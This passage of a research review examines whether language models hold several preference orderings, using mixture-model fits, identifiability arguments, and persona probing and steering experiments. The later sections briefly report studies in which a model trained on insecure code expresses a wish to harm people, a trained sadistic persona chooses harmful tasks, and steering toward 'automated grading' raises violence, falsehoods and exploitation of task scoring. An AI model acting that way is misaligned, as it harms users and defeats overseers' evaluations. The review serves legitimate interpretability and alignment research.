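Rejecting the narrow version doesn't establish that a mixture is correct. Chawla and colleagues don't report whether their own win probabilities satisfy the triangle inequality. If many triplets clearly violate it, a mixture with fixed weights isn't an exact account of their data either. Many reliable cycles among triplets that satisfy the inequality would be much better evidence for several orderings than the strong-form deficit is.

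Both sets of results could come from errors or cues tied to the particular pair, such as the fixed letters in one experiment and the fixed option order in the other. The models may also judge an item differently depending on what it is compared with, as the employer in Tversky's example does.

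## Fitting several orderings to repeated choices

The transitivity tests reject some models of choice without providing a replacement. Chawla and colleagues also fit an explicit alternative, in which a language model has up to five orderings and each answer follows one of them, apart from random error. They fit it to answers from the same seven open-weight language models on the same four lists of 50 items, and to human answers on one of those lists. The fit estimates the orderings and how often a language model uses each, and it can predict choices between items the language model hasn't yet compared.

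### The mixture model

Each answer comes about in three steps:

1. The chooser draws a component at random. Component k has weight π(k), which is the same for every pair.
2. With probability α(k), the chooser tosses a fair coin between the two items.
3. Otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry rule, using the scores that component k gives the items.

If θ(k,x) is the score of item x in component k, the win probability is

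p(x,y) = Σ π(k) · [ α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + e^(−(θ(k,x) − θ(k,y)))) ],

where the sum runs over the components. Suppose one component has a weight of 0.7 and puts x above y by 3 points, another has a weight of 0.3 and puts y above x by 2 points, and both toss a coin 20% of the time. Then x wins 86% of the answers that follow the first component and 20% of those that follow the second, or about 66% overall.

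Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, introduced the coin toss for contests that combine luck and skill. Their α is 0 for chess, 1 for roulette and in between for poker. An item with a much lower score almost never wins in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but it wins one time in ten when α is 0.2. Chawla and colleagues add the coin toss because language models often refuse to make hard ethical choices or state that they are picking at random.

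### The prior and the effective number of components

With 50 items and five components, the model has 254 free parameters: 245 scores, five coin-toss rates and four weights. Chawla and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian fit, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution over the parameters before any data) and updates it with the answers. The prior favours modest differences between scores, with a standard deviation of 1.

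Chawla and colleagues use a Dirichlet process for the weights, which works like breaking a stick. The first component gets a random share of the stick, the second a random share of what is left, and so on. A setting γ controls the size of the pieces, which average 1/(1 + γ) of the remaining stick, or two thirds if γ is 0.5. Later components therefore tend to get little weight unless the data support them. The process could continue forever, but they stop it at five components and give the fifth whatever is left.

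They then summarize the weights by an effective number of components:

k_eff = exp( −Σ π(k) ln π(k) ).

This equals 1 if one component has all the weight, 2 if two share it equally and 5 if five do. Weights of 90% and 10% give 1.38. The formula ignores how much the components differ, so two components that disagree only about Denver count as much as two opposite moral codes with the same weights.

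### Recovering known components

Chawla and colleagues checked the fitting procedure by generating artificial answers from known mixtures and trying to recover the parameters. They varied the number of components, the correlation between the components' scores (from 0 to 0.8) and the average coin-toss rate (from 5% to 90%).

With one true component, the fitted scores were almost exactly right. With five, they had a correlation of 0.95 with the true scores, but components with small weights were fitted less accurately and the fit underestimated the coin-toss rates. The method failed when there were many components with highly correlated scores, or when coin tosses dominated. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the method works well for up to four components, although they simulated only one, two, three and five.

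The first kind of failure is a concern for the questions of fact. If a language model knows roughly how large US cities are, all its components should resemble the true ranking and therefore one another. A larger limitation is that the study generated all its artificial data from the mixture model, so it doesn't show how many components the method would find if the answers came from something else, such as one ordering with some items noisier than others.

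### How many components the models have

The table shows the average effective number of components in each fit. An asterisk marks the four fits in which the sampling algorithm failed a convergence check, so those figures are less reliable.

| Model | Runaway car | Jokes | Isotopes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
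| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 2.82 | 2.02 | 2.36 | 2.31 |

The number of components varies as much between tasks as between models. OLMo 3 7B has one component for isotopes and nearly five for cities, while Gemma 4 31B has one for every task except jokes. The fits don't link the components of one task to those of another, so they give no evidence that a model has a fixed set of outlooks. Such a set could still produce this pattern if the outlooks agreed on some subjects and not on others.

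The paper's uncertainty ranges are very narrow, for example 4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the runaway car. They are calculated assuming that the mixture model is correct, so they measure how precisely the data determine the weights under that assumption, not whether the components exist.

### Ethical codes in the runaway-car task

The people in the runaway-car task come from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked humans whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The models' components can therefore be compared directly with those in the human answers.

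The human answers split into three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Chawla and colleagues call this ethic vulnerability-protective. The second, which they call status-protective, has 26% and saves doctors, executives and people who obey the law at the expense of children and pregnant women. The third has 15% and no obvious interpretation.

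Gemma 4 31B has a single component, which correlates moderately with the largest human one (rank correlation 0.68). Two rankings with this correlation typically agree on about three pairs in four, so the model and the majority of humans would sacrifice different people in about a quarter of the dilemmas.

Gemma 3 12B, an earlier and smaller model, has two components that fit neither ethic. One saves pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller. The overall rankings of the two Gemma models are almost unrelated (correlation 0.06). Chawla and colleagues regard this as a success for alignment in the newer model and link it to earlier findings that alignment improves with size. But the two models also belong to different generations, so comparing them can't separate the effect of size from that of changes in training.

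### Components on questions of fact

The city population and isotope half-life tasks serve as controls because they have correct answers and don't involve values. They have an average of 2.34 components, compared with 2.42 for the two subjective tasks. If components came only from competing values, the control tasks should need just one each.

A model's components can rank the same city very differently. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. In DeepSeek-R1 14B, two components, with weights of 29% and 12%, put it third, almost level with New York, while the component with the largest weight puts it 41st. Louisville's rank varies in a similar way across the components of Qwen 2.5 14B.

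Chawla and colleagues therefore propose that multiple components reflect coherent but conflicting systems of value in value-laden tasks, and "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular items, in factual tasks. This is a sensible reading of the Denver result, but the distinction is based on the subject of the questions, and nothing in the fit distinguishes a value from a mistake. A language model could be just as confused about whom to sacrifice as about the size of Denver. The component of Gemma 3 12B that spares pregnant women but not the child in the stroller looks more like confusion than a system of value.

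The Denver case also doesn't need several complete orderings. DeepSeek's component scores follow true population closely overall, so its components mostly agree. They disagree strikingly about a few cities, much as the two orderings in the earlier example disagreed only about AI citizenship. One scale with a very large variance for Denver would describe the case almost as well.

The explanation for isotopes is that models with partial knowledge get confused in several ways, while models without it use a single uninformative ranking. OLMo 3 7B is supposed to belong to the second group. But it violated strong transitivity with an excess of 0.077, the fifth largest of the 27 that Chawla and colleagues report, whereas a model that knew nothing and guessed would show no excess.

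A single Bradley–Terry component always satisfies the strong form, with or without coin tosses, so it can't reproduce any of this excess. Seven other one-component fits have the same limitation, and all seven also had significant violations. The excess averaged 0.033 for these eight fits and 0.041 for the rest, so the mixture often has only one component even where the transitivity test shows a good deal of structure. One possible reason is position bias, which largely cancels in the fit because both option orders are combined. If so, one component could be correct, and the violations would not be evidence for several orderings.

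### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

A mixture with more components can always fit its training data more closely, so Chawla and colleagues test the mixture on new pairs. They randomly divide the 1,225 pairs in each list into five groups, leave out all the answers for one group, fit the model to the other four and predict the win probabilities in the missing group. They repeat this for each group and measure the mean squared error.

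This test is demanding because the model is fitted without any answers for the pairs it must predict. Its predictions are based on how each item fared against about 39 others. The test compares the mixture with two simpler models, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and one with coin tosses.

It predicts at least as well as both in most cases. By task, the results are:

- Runaway car: among the largest gains.
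- Isotopes: also among the largest gains.
- Cities: little or no gain.
- Jokes: little or no gain.

The gains on the first two tasks are evidence that one scale with equal noise misses a predictable pattern in the choices. They show that the extra components do more than fit sampling error.

However, Chawla and colleagues go further, writing that the mixture predicts better exactly where the data have the structure it is designed to capture. They describe the fits for cities and jokes as nearly single-component, but their own counts contradict this. Four of the seven models have more than two components for cities, five have more than 1.6 for jokes, and the average for cities (2.31) is almost the same as for isotopes (2.36). A high count therefore doesn't reliably come with better predictions. For some models, the simple baseline may already predict city comparisons so well that the mixture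 can add little. That can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 3 7B had both 4.86 components and a large excess of 0.063 on cities.

### Noise and prompts that can pass for orderings

Neither of the simpler models allows some items to be noisier than others, because the coin toss affects every pair in a component equally. If a language model has one ordering of the cities but its choices about Denver are very noisy, both simpler models will mispredict Denver's pairs, just as a scale with one fixed variance would mispredict the pairs that include AI citizenship. Two components, one with Denver near the top and one with it near the bottom, will predict the missing pairs much better.

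The mixture would predict better in this comparison even though the language model has only one ordering. The obvious alternative to test it against is the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used, which has a separate variance for each item and needs about 100 parameters for 50 items, compared with the mixture's 254. If the mixture still predicted better, especially on pairs that complete a cycle of majorities, unequal noise would no longer be a good explanation.

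The fit also combines answers to different prompts, because it uses only the number of times each item beat each other item, added up over the four prompts and both option orders. Two of the four prompts for jokes give the model the role of a professional comedian, and the other two give it no role. If the model ranked the jokes one way as a comedian and another way without the role, the fit could find two components with equal weights, even though each prompt had a single ordering.

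Chawla and colleagues repeated the transitivity test within each prompt and option order, but the mixture fits have no such control. Refitting the mixture to each prompt separately would show whether the same components appear each time. If they do, their weights should also stay the same across wordings if the mixture is fixed, which the same refits could test.

Position bias could have a similar effect. If a chooser has a single ordering and a constant push of 3 (in log-odds) towards the first option, averaging over both orders gives a win probability of 55% for a preference of 1, 75% for a preference of 3 and 98% for a preference of 6. Between the first case and the last, the preference grows sixfold, but the log-odds of the averaged answers grow 18-fold, from 0.2 to 3.7. In a Bradley–Terry model, log-odds grow in proportion to the difference in scores, and adding coin tosses makes them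 grow more slowly, so the model can't match this pattern with or without coin tosses. Several components that agree about distant items and disagree about close ones would match it better, because close pairs look like ties and distant pairs are nearly certain. A biased chooser with one ordering might therefore appear to have several.

This problem also occurs in other kinds of mixture. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) show that when the formula for each component is slightly wrong, the estimated number of components keeps growing with more data, under certain conditions, because the fit uses extra components to compensate for the error. If the researcher sets an upper limit, the estimate typically settles there.

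The two highest counts, 4.89 and 4.86, are close to the limit of five. Counts this high require all five components to have fairly similar weights, such as 26%, 22%, 20%, 17% and 15%. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this statistical model, since it assumes that the data determine the components uniquely. Still, a count this close to the limit is weak evidence of how many orderings a language model has. Raising the limit to ten or refitting with half the data would be a simple test. If either changed the count much, the count would reflect the method more than the language model.

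### Different mixtures, identical choices

Even unlimited data on pairwise choices may not determine the orderings. Suppose one chooser follows the ordering ABCD half the time and BADC the other half, while another follows ABDC half the time and BACD the other half. Both choose A over B half the time and C over D half the time, and both always choose A or B over C or D. The two choosers have identical choice probabilities for all six pairs but no ordering in common.

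*Identification in Stochastic Choice* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2026) uses these four orderings to describe voters who rank four transport policies, and credits the underlying observation to Fishburn (1998). In the example, ABCD and BADC each have a weight of 1/4, ABDC has 3/8 and BACD has 1/8. The voters with the ordering ABDC are suburban commuters. Moving equal weight from the first two orderings to the last two, or back, changes no vote share, so the commuters could be anything from a quarter to five eighths of the population. Asking the voters to choose among three or four policies at once wouldn't narrow that range, because those shares stay the same too.

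The vote shares show how many people prefer A to B and how many prefer C to D, but not whether they are the same people. The names Chawla and colleagues give to the human components depend on this information. Calling a component a status-protective ethic implies that the answers that save doctors and the answers that sacrifice pregnant women come from the same outlook, which the totals for each pair only partly determine. A researcher could check this for humans by grouping the answers by respondent. For language models, the check would need several answers from one session, which this experiment didn't collect.

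The Bradley–Terry formula narrows the possibilities, because each component's win probabilities must all come from one score per item. With four items, a mixture of two components has seven unknowns (three scores in each component, plus one weight) but only six win probabilities to determine them. With five items, it has nine unknowns and ten win probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that the win probabilities for five items determine both components and their weights, except in a vanishingly small set of special cases.

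*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) shows that, in special cases, different mixtures of two or more components produce the same pairwise choice rates. In the paper's construction, all items but one have equal scores. For example, the first of two equally weighted components might choose the remaining item over any other 90% of the time and the second 50% of the time. The item then wins 70% of its comparisons, as it would if the two figures were 80% and 60%.

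Much less is known about models with more than two components. In *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) say the two-component proof answered a long-standing question and note that many other questions remain open. Most of the fits to the runaway-car answers have more than two components, so the proof doesn't cover them.

The coin toss creates a further problem, and this one affects every fit that uses fewer than all five components. Write σ(x) for the Bradley–Terry win probability at a score difference of x, so that σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x). Then

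α/2 + (1 − α)·σ(x) = (1 − α/2)·σ(x) + (α/2)·σ(−x).

The left side is one component with coin tosses. The right side is two components without coin tosses, where the second has the first's scores with the signs reversed. A model that follows one ordering but tosses a coin 20% of the time has exactly the same choice probabilities as a model that follows the ordering 90% of the time and its reverse 10% of the time. The effective number of components is 1 in the first description and 1.38 in the second. If the model tosses a coin half the time, the numbers are 1 and 1.75. Pairwise data can't distinguish the two descriptions, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

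This matters for the human answers because the second component roughly reverses the first. If the reversal were exact and neither component tossed coins, a single vulnerability-protective component with a weight of 85% that tossed a coin 61% of the time could replace the two components weighted 59% and 26%. A sizable minority with a status-protective ethic would then look the same as widespread indecision. The second component can be evidence for a separate ethic only where it differs from a mirror image of the first.

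Mixtures of orderings are also harder to tell apart when the chooser is very decisive. In the example with four items, suppose each ordering is a Bradley–Terry component with a gap of 5 points between neighbours. In the mixture of ABCD and BADC, D beats A about once in 300 answers and C beats A about once in 22,000. In the mixture of ABDC and BACD, the two rates are swapped. These rare upsets could in principle show which mixture is correct, but observing them would take hundreds of answers to each question. If language models become more decisive as they get larger, their orderings will become harder to identify from pairwise choices alone.

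### Checking the components independently

Besides the problem of correlated noise, Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that no evidence from outside the fit confirms the components. They also suggest replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with a more flexible one that includes features such as the prompt and option order, which would help with some of the problems above.

Without such confirmation, comparisons of components across models are also uncertain. Chawla and colleagues report that some models with dissimilar overall rankings of the people in the runaway-car task, such as DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, still share components. One of these two models has about five components and the other has four, which gives about 20 pairs to compare. Two unrelated rankings of 50 items typically have a correlation of about 0.14 in one direction or the other, and the best of 20 such pairs would reach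 about 0.27 by chance, so only correlations well above 0.27 suggest that the models share a component.

To confirm this, Chawla and colleagues propose examining the reasoning models write before answering, or their internal activations. Denver would be a good first test because DeepSeek-R1 14B writes out its reasoning. If two of its components really rank Denver third, the reasoning behind about 41% of its answers on Denver should include a population of several million for the city. That share should be about the same whichever city Denver is compared with.

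## Personas and internal representations as carriers of orderings

To confirm the components of a fitted mixture, researchers would have to find something inside the model that encodes several orderings. When a model answers an identical prompt with a single letter, however, it can't first pick one of those orderings at random. It does the same calculation every time (apart from small differences in how the servers run it), and chance enters only when the software samples the letter. At most, the model can compute a probability for each letter that averages over several orderings, which gives the same win probabilities as a mixture. Different orderings can each determine a whole answer only if something varies before the choice, such as the wording, the task or the reasoning that the model writes first.

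### Characters, shards or a single evaluator

One possible carrier of an ordering is the character that the model plays. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that language models learn to simulate many characters as they learn to predict text during pre-training. To predict a speech by Barack Obama, for example, a model needs some representation of Obama. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant.

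The account by Marks and colleagues would explain why training a model to write insecure code can also make it express a desire to harm people. Someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so the training changes what sort of character the Assistant is. The same training no longer has this broad effect if the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

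*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by its consistent values, so someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends still has one persona. By this definition, a model that favours one country in a Reddit post and another in an essay hasn't necessarily changed persona. The paper also describes the Assistant as assembled from fragments of many speakers. If so, a single character could have conflicting values.

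Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 mainly to explain human values, holds that reinforcement creates many separate influences on decisions, called shards, and that each becomes active in situations like those where it was rewarded. A child might have one shard that leads them to reach for juice when they see it and another that leads them to seek a parent's approval. Even in a language model that plays no characters, one shard might push the model towards saving lives and another towards not offending the user, and the choice would depend on which shard the question triggered.

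A third possibility is that the model has a single evaluative system whose inputs change with the context. Similarly, a travel agent who uses the same method for every client still ranks the same hotels differently for a family and for a business traveller.

| Account | What activations should contain | How choices should change |
|---|---|---|
| Selected characters | A representation of the current character | Choices on unrelated subjects shift together |
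| Shards | Separate signals, each present only with its trigger | Shifts are local, and cycles can occur if different pairs trigger different shards |
| One evaluative system | A common signal that predicts and controls choices in every context | Choices shift when the context changes what the options mean or what counts as good |

These accounts can overlap. Several characters could share one evaluative system, for example, and a character's values could consist of shards.

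### Politicians on request

Mazeika and colleagues had a language model play US politicians by adding a line such as "You are Joe Biden" before the usual question. Their main comparison of political views used Llama 3.3 70B. The fitted utilities of the Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez personas had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the Sanders and Donald Trump personas had a correlation of 0.13.

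A single network can produce clearly different orderings when prompted to. This doesn't show that the network holds the values behind them, since a person who follows politics could also guess how Sanders and Trump would answer.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained simulated preferences into a model. Llama 3.3 70B answered each question as six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, and they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the citizens' votes. The 8B model's agreement with the majority vote on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A model trained this way would be a good test for the mixture fits, because its training answers come from known simulated citizens.

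### Finding a preference vector

*Utility Engineering* uses linear probes on a model's activations for one outcome at a time. Each probe estimates the mean and variance of the outcome's Thurstonian utility, and its estimates are more accurate in deeper layers and larger models. Because the probe's input doesn't include the other option, its mean scores always form a single ordering. The probe's accuracy shows that the network computes something about each outcome that predicts the model's choices, but the method can't detect preferences that depend on which outcomes are being compared.

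Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used a similar method to study what happens when the persona changes. They collected 6,000 tasks from five public datasets, including real ChatGPT requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The procedure was as follows:

1. Gemma 3 27B chose between pairs of tasks, and the researchers fitted a Thurstonian utility to each task.
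2. They gave the model each task alone and recorded its activations at the marker that ends the user's turn.
3. They used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, to predict the utilities from the activations.

The regression weights define a direction in activation space, called the preference vector. On held-out tasks, the regression's predictions correlated with Gemma's utilities at about 0.83 to 0.87, depending on the test. The same method applied to Qwen 3.5 122B gave a correlation of about 0.95 on held-out tasks.

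A probe could do well just by recognizing the type of task. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained it on 13 topics and tested it on a fourteenth. On the new topic, it beat a similar probe trained on a separate text model's representations by a wider margin than it did on familiar topics.

They also changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example from being fascinated by TED talks on AI to finding them painfully dull. The score for the task matching that sentence changed more than the scores for the other 49 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. The task stayed the same, so the probe must be detecting more than the task's subject.

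The success on new topics counts against the idea that preferences consist only of topic-specific shards. But when the researchers removed the preference vector from the activations and trained a new probe on the rest, the new probe did almost as well on familiar topics and very badly on new ones. They regard the remaining signals as topic-specific confounds, but topic-specific shards would produce the same result. Steering the model along the directions the new probe found would help to show whether they affect its choices.

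### How well a probe transfers to other personas

For the persona tests, Gilg and colleagues wrote prompts for a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. They chose these personas from a larger set because the personas' preferences differed. The correlation between the utilities of any two personas, including the Assistant, which had no persona prompt, was at most 0.51.

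They trained a separate probe on Gemma's activations for each of the seven personas and tested each one on the other six. If the personas had entirely separate representations, the Assistant's probe should produce a meaningless ranking for Damien Kross or repeat the Assistant's ranking. If the personas shared a single representation, the probe should predict his preferences about as well as it predicts the Assistant's.

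Probes trained on one persona partly predicted a new persona's utilities, with an average correlation of about 0.44. In all 42 combinations, this correlation was higher than the one between the two personas' utilities, so the probes did better than they would have by assuming that the new persona had the old one's preferences. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71.

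This pattern suggests that different personas share a mechanism for evaluating tasks. Part of the signal seems to represent how strongly the current persona prefers a task, whichever persona that is, and the persona determines which tasks produce a strong signal. The incomplete transfer suggests that other parts of the signal mean different things under different personas.

However, a probe can fairly easily exceed the correlation between the two personas' utilities, because it partly averages out the noise in the measured utilities. Suppose the Assistant's measured utilities have a correlation of 0.9 with its true ones. A probe that recovered the true ones perfectly and ignored the new persona could raise a correlation of 0.40 to 0.44. Noise reduction can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one, so the most convincing cases are personas whose preferences oppose the Assistant's.

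One experiment tested characters that other researchers had trained into the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. A misaligned character's utilities correlated at −0.14 with the standard model's, but the standard model's probe predicted the character's utilities with a correlation of 0.25.

The shared part of the signal may be fairly small. Among the six prompted personas on Gemma, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the persona that was answering, but 0.67 with those of the persona the probe was trained on. The researchers checked whether the Assistant's ordering underlies every other persona's. After they adjusted for both the training and the target persona, the predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's, so the Assistant had no special role here.

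### Where transfer fails

The first author, posting on a forum as gilg_oscar, said that transfer works less well for personas that differ more from the Assistant. For example, the Damien Kross persona prefers harmful requests to harmless ones, but with his prompt the probe still scored harmless requests higher, though by a smaller margin. The order reversed only in Gemma, and only when the researchers took the activations at the end of a prewritten reply.

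Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic persona into Qwen's weights, and the resulting model chose the harmful task 78% of the time. Probes almost completely failed to transfer between this persona and the Assistant. Each probe predicted its own persona's utilities well, with a correlation of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. The correlation was −0.10 when the Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities, and 0.05 when the sadist's probe predicted the Assistant's.

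The researchers suggest that fine-tuning gave the sadist a partly separate preference structure. But transfer partly worked for the characters trained into Llama, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the failure. The full set of comparisons between prompted personas used Gemma, which is much smaller than Qwen. The researchers acknowledge that a smaller model may use a shared representation for several personas that a larger model would represent separately. Repeating the full set on Qwen would help distinguish these explanations.

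### Steering choices with the vector

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. With the Damien Kross prompt, this raised the share of answers choosing a given task from 6% to 94%, and the effect was similar for the other personas. The intervention could even make Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one, so the vector doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. An earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reported only a weak but significant effect.

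On Qwen, the same method shifted choices by only about six percentage points in a pilot with ten pairs, and stronger steering didn't increase the shift much. The probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's, so a probe that predicts utilities well doesn't necessarily steer choices well.

The steering result on Gemma is weaker evidence for shared values than the probe's transfer is, because a vector that meant "choose this one" would work for every persona even if each evaluated tasks differently.

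In an experiment with open-ended questions, adding the vector raised the evilness rating of Damien Kross's answers from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale. This suggests that the vector strengthens the current persona's values, whatever they are. However, in the paper's example, the unsteered model refuses to play Damien Kross, so steering may have raised the rating partly by suppressing that refusal.

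Gemma also makes nearly the same choices without the vector. Removing it from the activations changed only 1–2% of choices, even at the layer where steering worked best, while removing a random direction changed between 4% and 25%. If Gemma has one evaluative system, it must be spread over many directions.

Another experiment suggests roughly where the choice forms. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the user's turn from a prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the choice in 57% of cases. The effect was strongest in layers 28 to 34, while steering worked in layers 17 to 26, so Gemma may evaluate the tasks in earlier layers and store its choice in later ones.

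It stores a position, among other things. In a smaller set of prompts, copying reversed the choice about 84% of the time when the tasks were the same, and still did so about 31% of the time when the new prompt contained two unrelated tasks.

### Do base models contain many personas?

A base model, which hasn't been post-trained, should give a clearer view of the characters that post-training selects from. In the ladder experiment, GLM-4.5 Base passed on 10.1% of curves, while its post-trained hybrid version passed on 79.5% (70.7% with reasoning). On its website, *Incoherent Values?* calls this "strong support" for the view that base models are superpositions of many personas.

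If the base model were a simple superposition of many characters, averaged with fixed weights, it would be a mixture of their orderings. Such a mixture can't produce real reversals when every character prefers the higher steps.

The persona account can explain the failures if some characters prefer the lower steps, or if small changes in wording alter the characters' weights. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes the distribution of characters in a pretrained model as uneven, but an uneven distribution alone wouldn't make a curve fall. Without a prediction of which wordings favour which characters, shifting weights could explain almost any result.

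A simpler explanation is that base models are bad at forced-choice questions. They have been trained to continue documents, but not to obey an instruction to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers also couldn't check whether GLM-4.5 Base ranks the steps correctly in direct comparisons, because they didn't have the hardware at the time.

The other measures in *Incoherent Values?* also make that explanation less convincing. A steadily rising or falling curve explains 96.4% of the variation in the base model's win rates, and 87.4% of the model's curves have a significant upward trend. Both figures are the second highest among the 16 configurations. (According to an appendix, the base model's trend runs in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with the 87.4% figure.) A model that didn't understand the questions would be unlikely to respond to the ladders so regularly.

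Much of the gap may therefore come from the scoring, which counts even tiny dips as failures but lets ties pass. The base model's curves have such dips, while the hybrid's answers at temperature 0 produce many ties. If all six steps in a curve had the same independent chance of not falling, that chance would be about 68% for the base model and 96% for the hybrid without reasoning, a much smaller difference than the one between their pass rates.

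Scoring both models by token probabilities would make the comparison fair. The researchers could then give the base model either a named character or a few answered questions with no character. If the base model is averaging over personas, naming one should make the curves steadier. If the format is the problem, the answered questions should steady the curves at least as much as the named character does.

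### Orderings when no persona is named

Most of this evidence comes from personas that researchers chose and then prompted or trained into a model. It shows that a network can express several orderings, but not that it uses them when a user simply asks a question.

The limited evidence suggests that the Assistant's ordering dominates by default. Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's utilities for 200 tasks with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." These utilities correlated at 0.975 with those measured without a persona prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared models' activations when they play different characters, and found that the Assistant differs from the others along the main direction in which characters vary. Both results fit the idea that post-training makes one character the default. But utilities fitted to many answers could hide occasional departures from the Assistant's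 ordering.

*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* provides the closest thing to evidence of an unprompted change. The researchers built a vector from pairs of prompts that differed in whether a human or an automated system would grade the answer. Steering Qwen 3.6 27B with it changed how often the model was violent, stated falsehoods or exploited flaws in a task's scoring, although nobody had given it a character to play. The researchers link this to their earlier suggestion that a model's persona may depend on the context, but say they are unsure how to interpret the results. Because they measured behaviour in safety tests, it is unclear whether the model's ranking of outcomes changed.

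A more direct test would first measure the orderings and activations of several named characters. The model would then write a news article or a Reddit post, or reason before choosing, without being given a character's name. If the model is using the same characters in these tasks, researchers should be able to identify the active one from the activations just before each choice, and that character's ordering should predict the choice better than the Assistant's does. The components of a mixture fitted to these choices should also match the characters' orderings. If these predictions fail, the task may be changing the choices in some other way, even though the model can play all of those characters on request.
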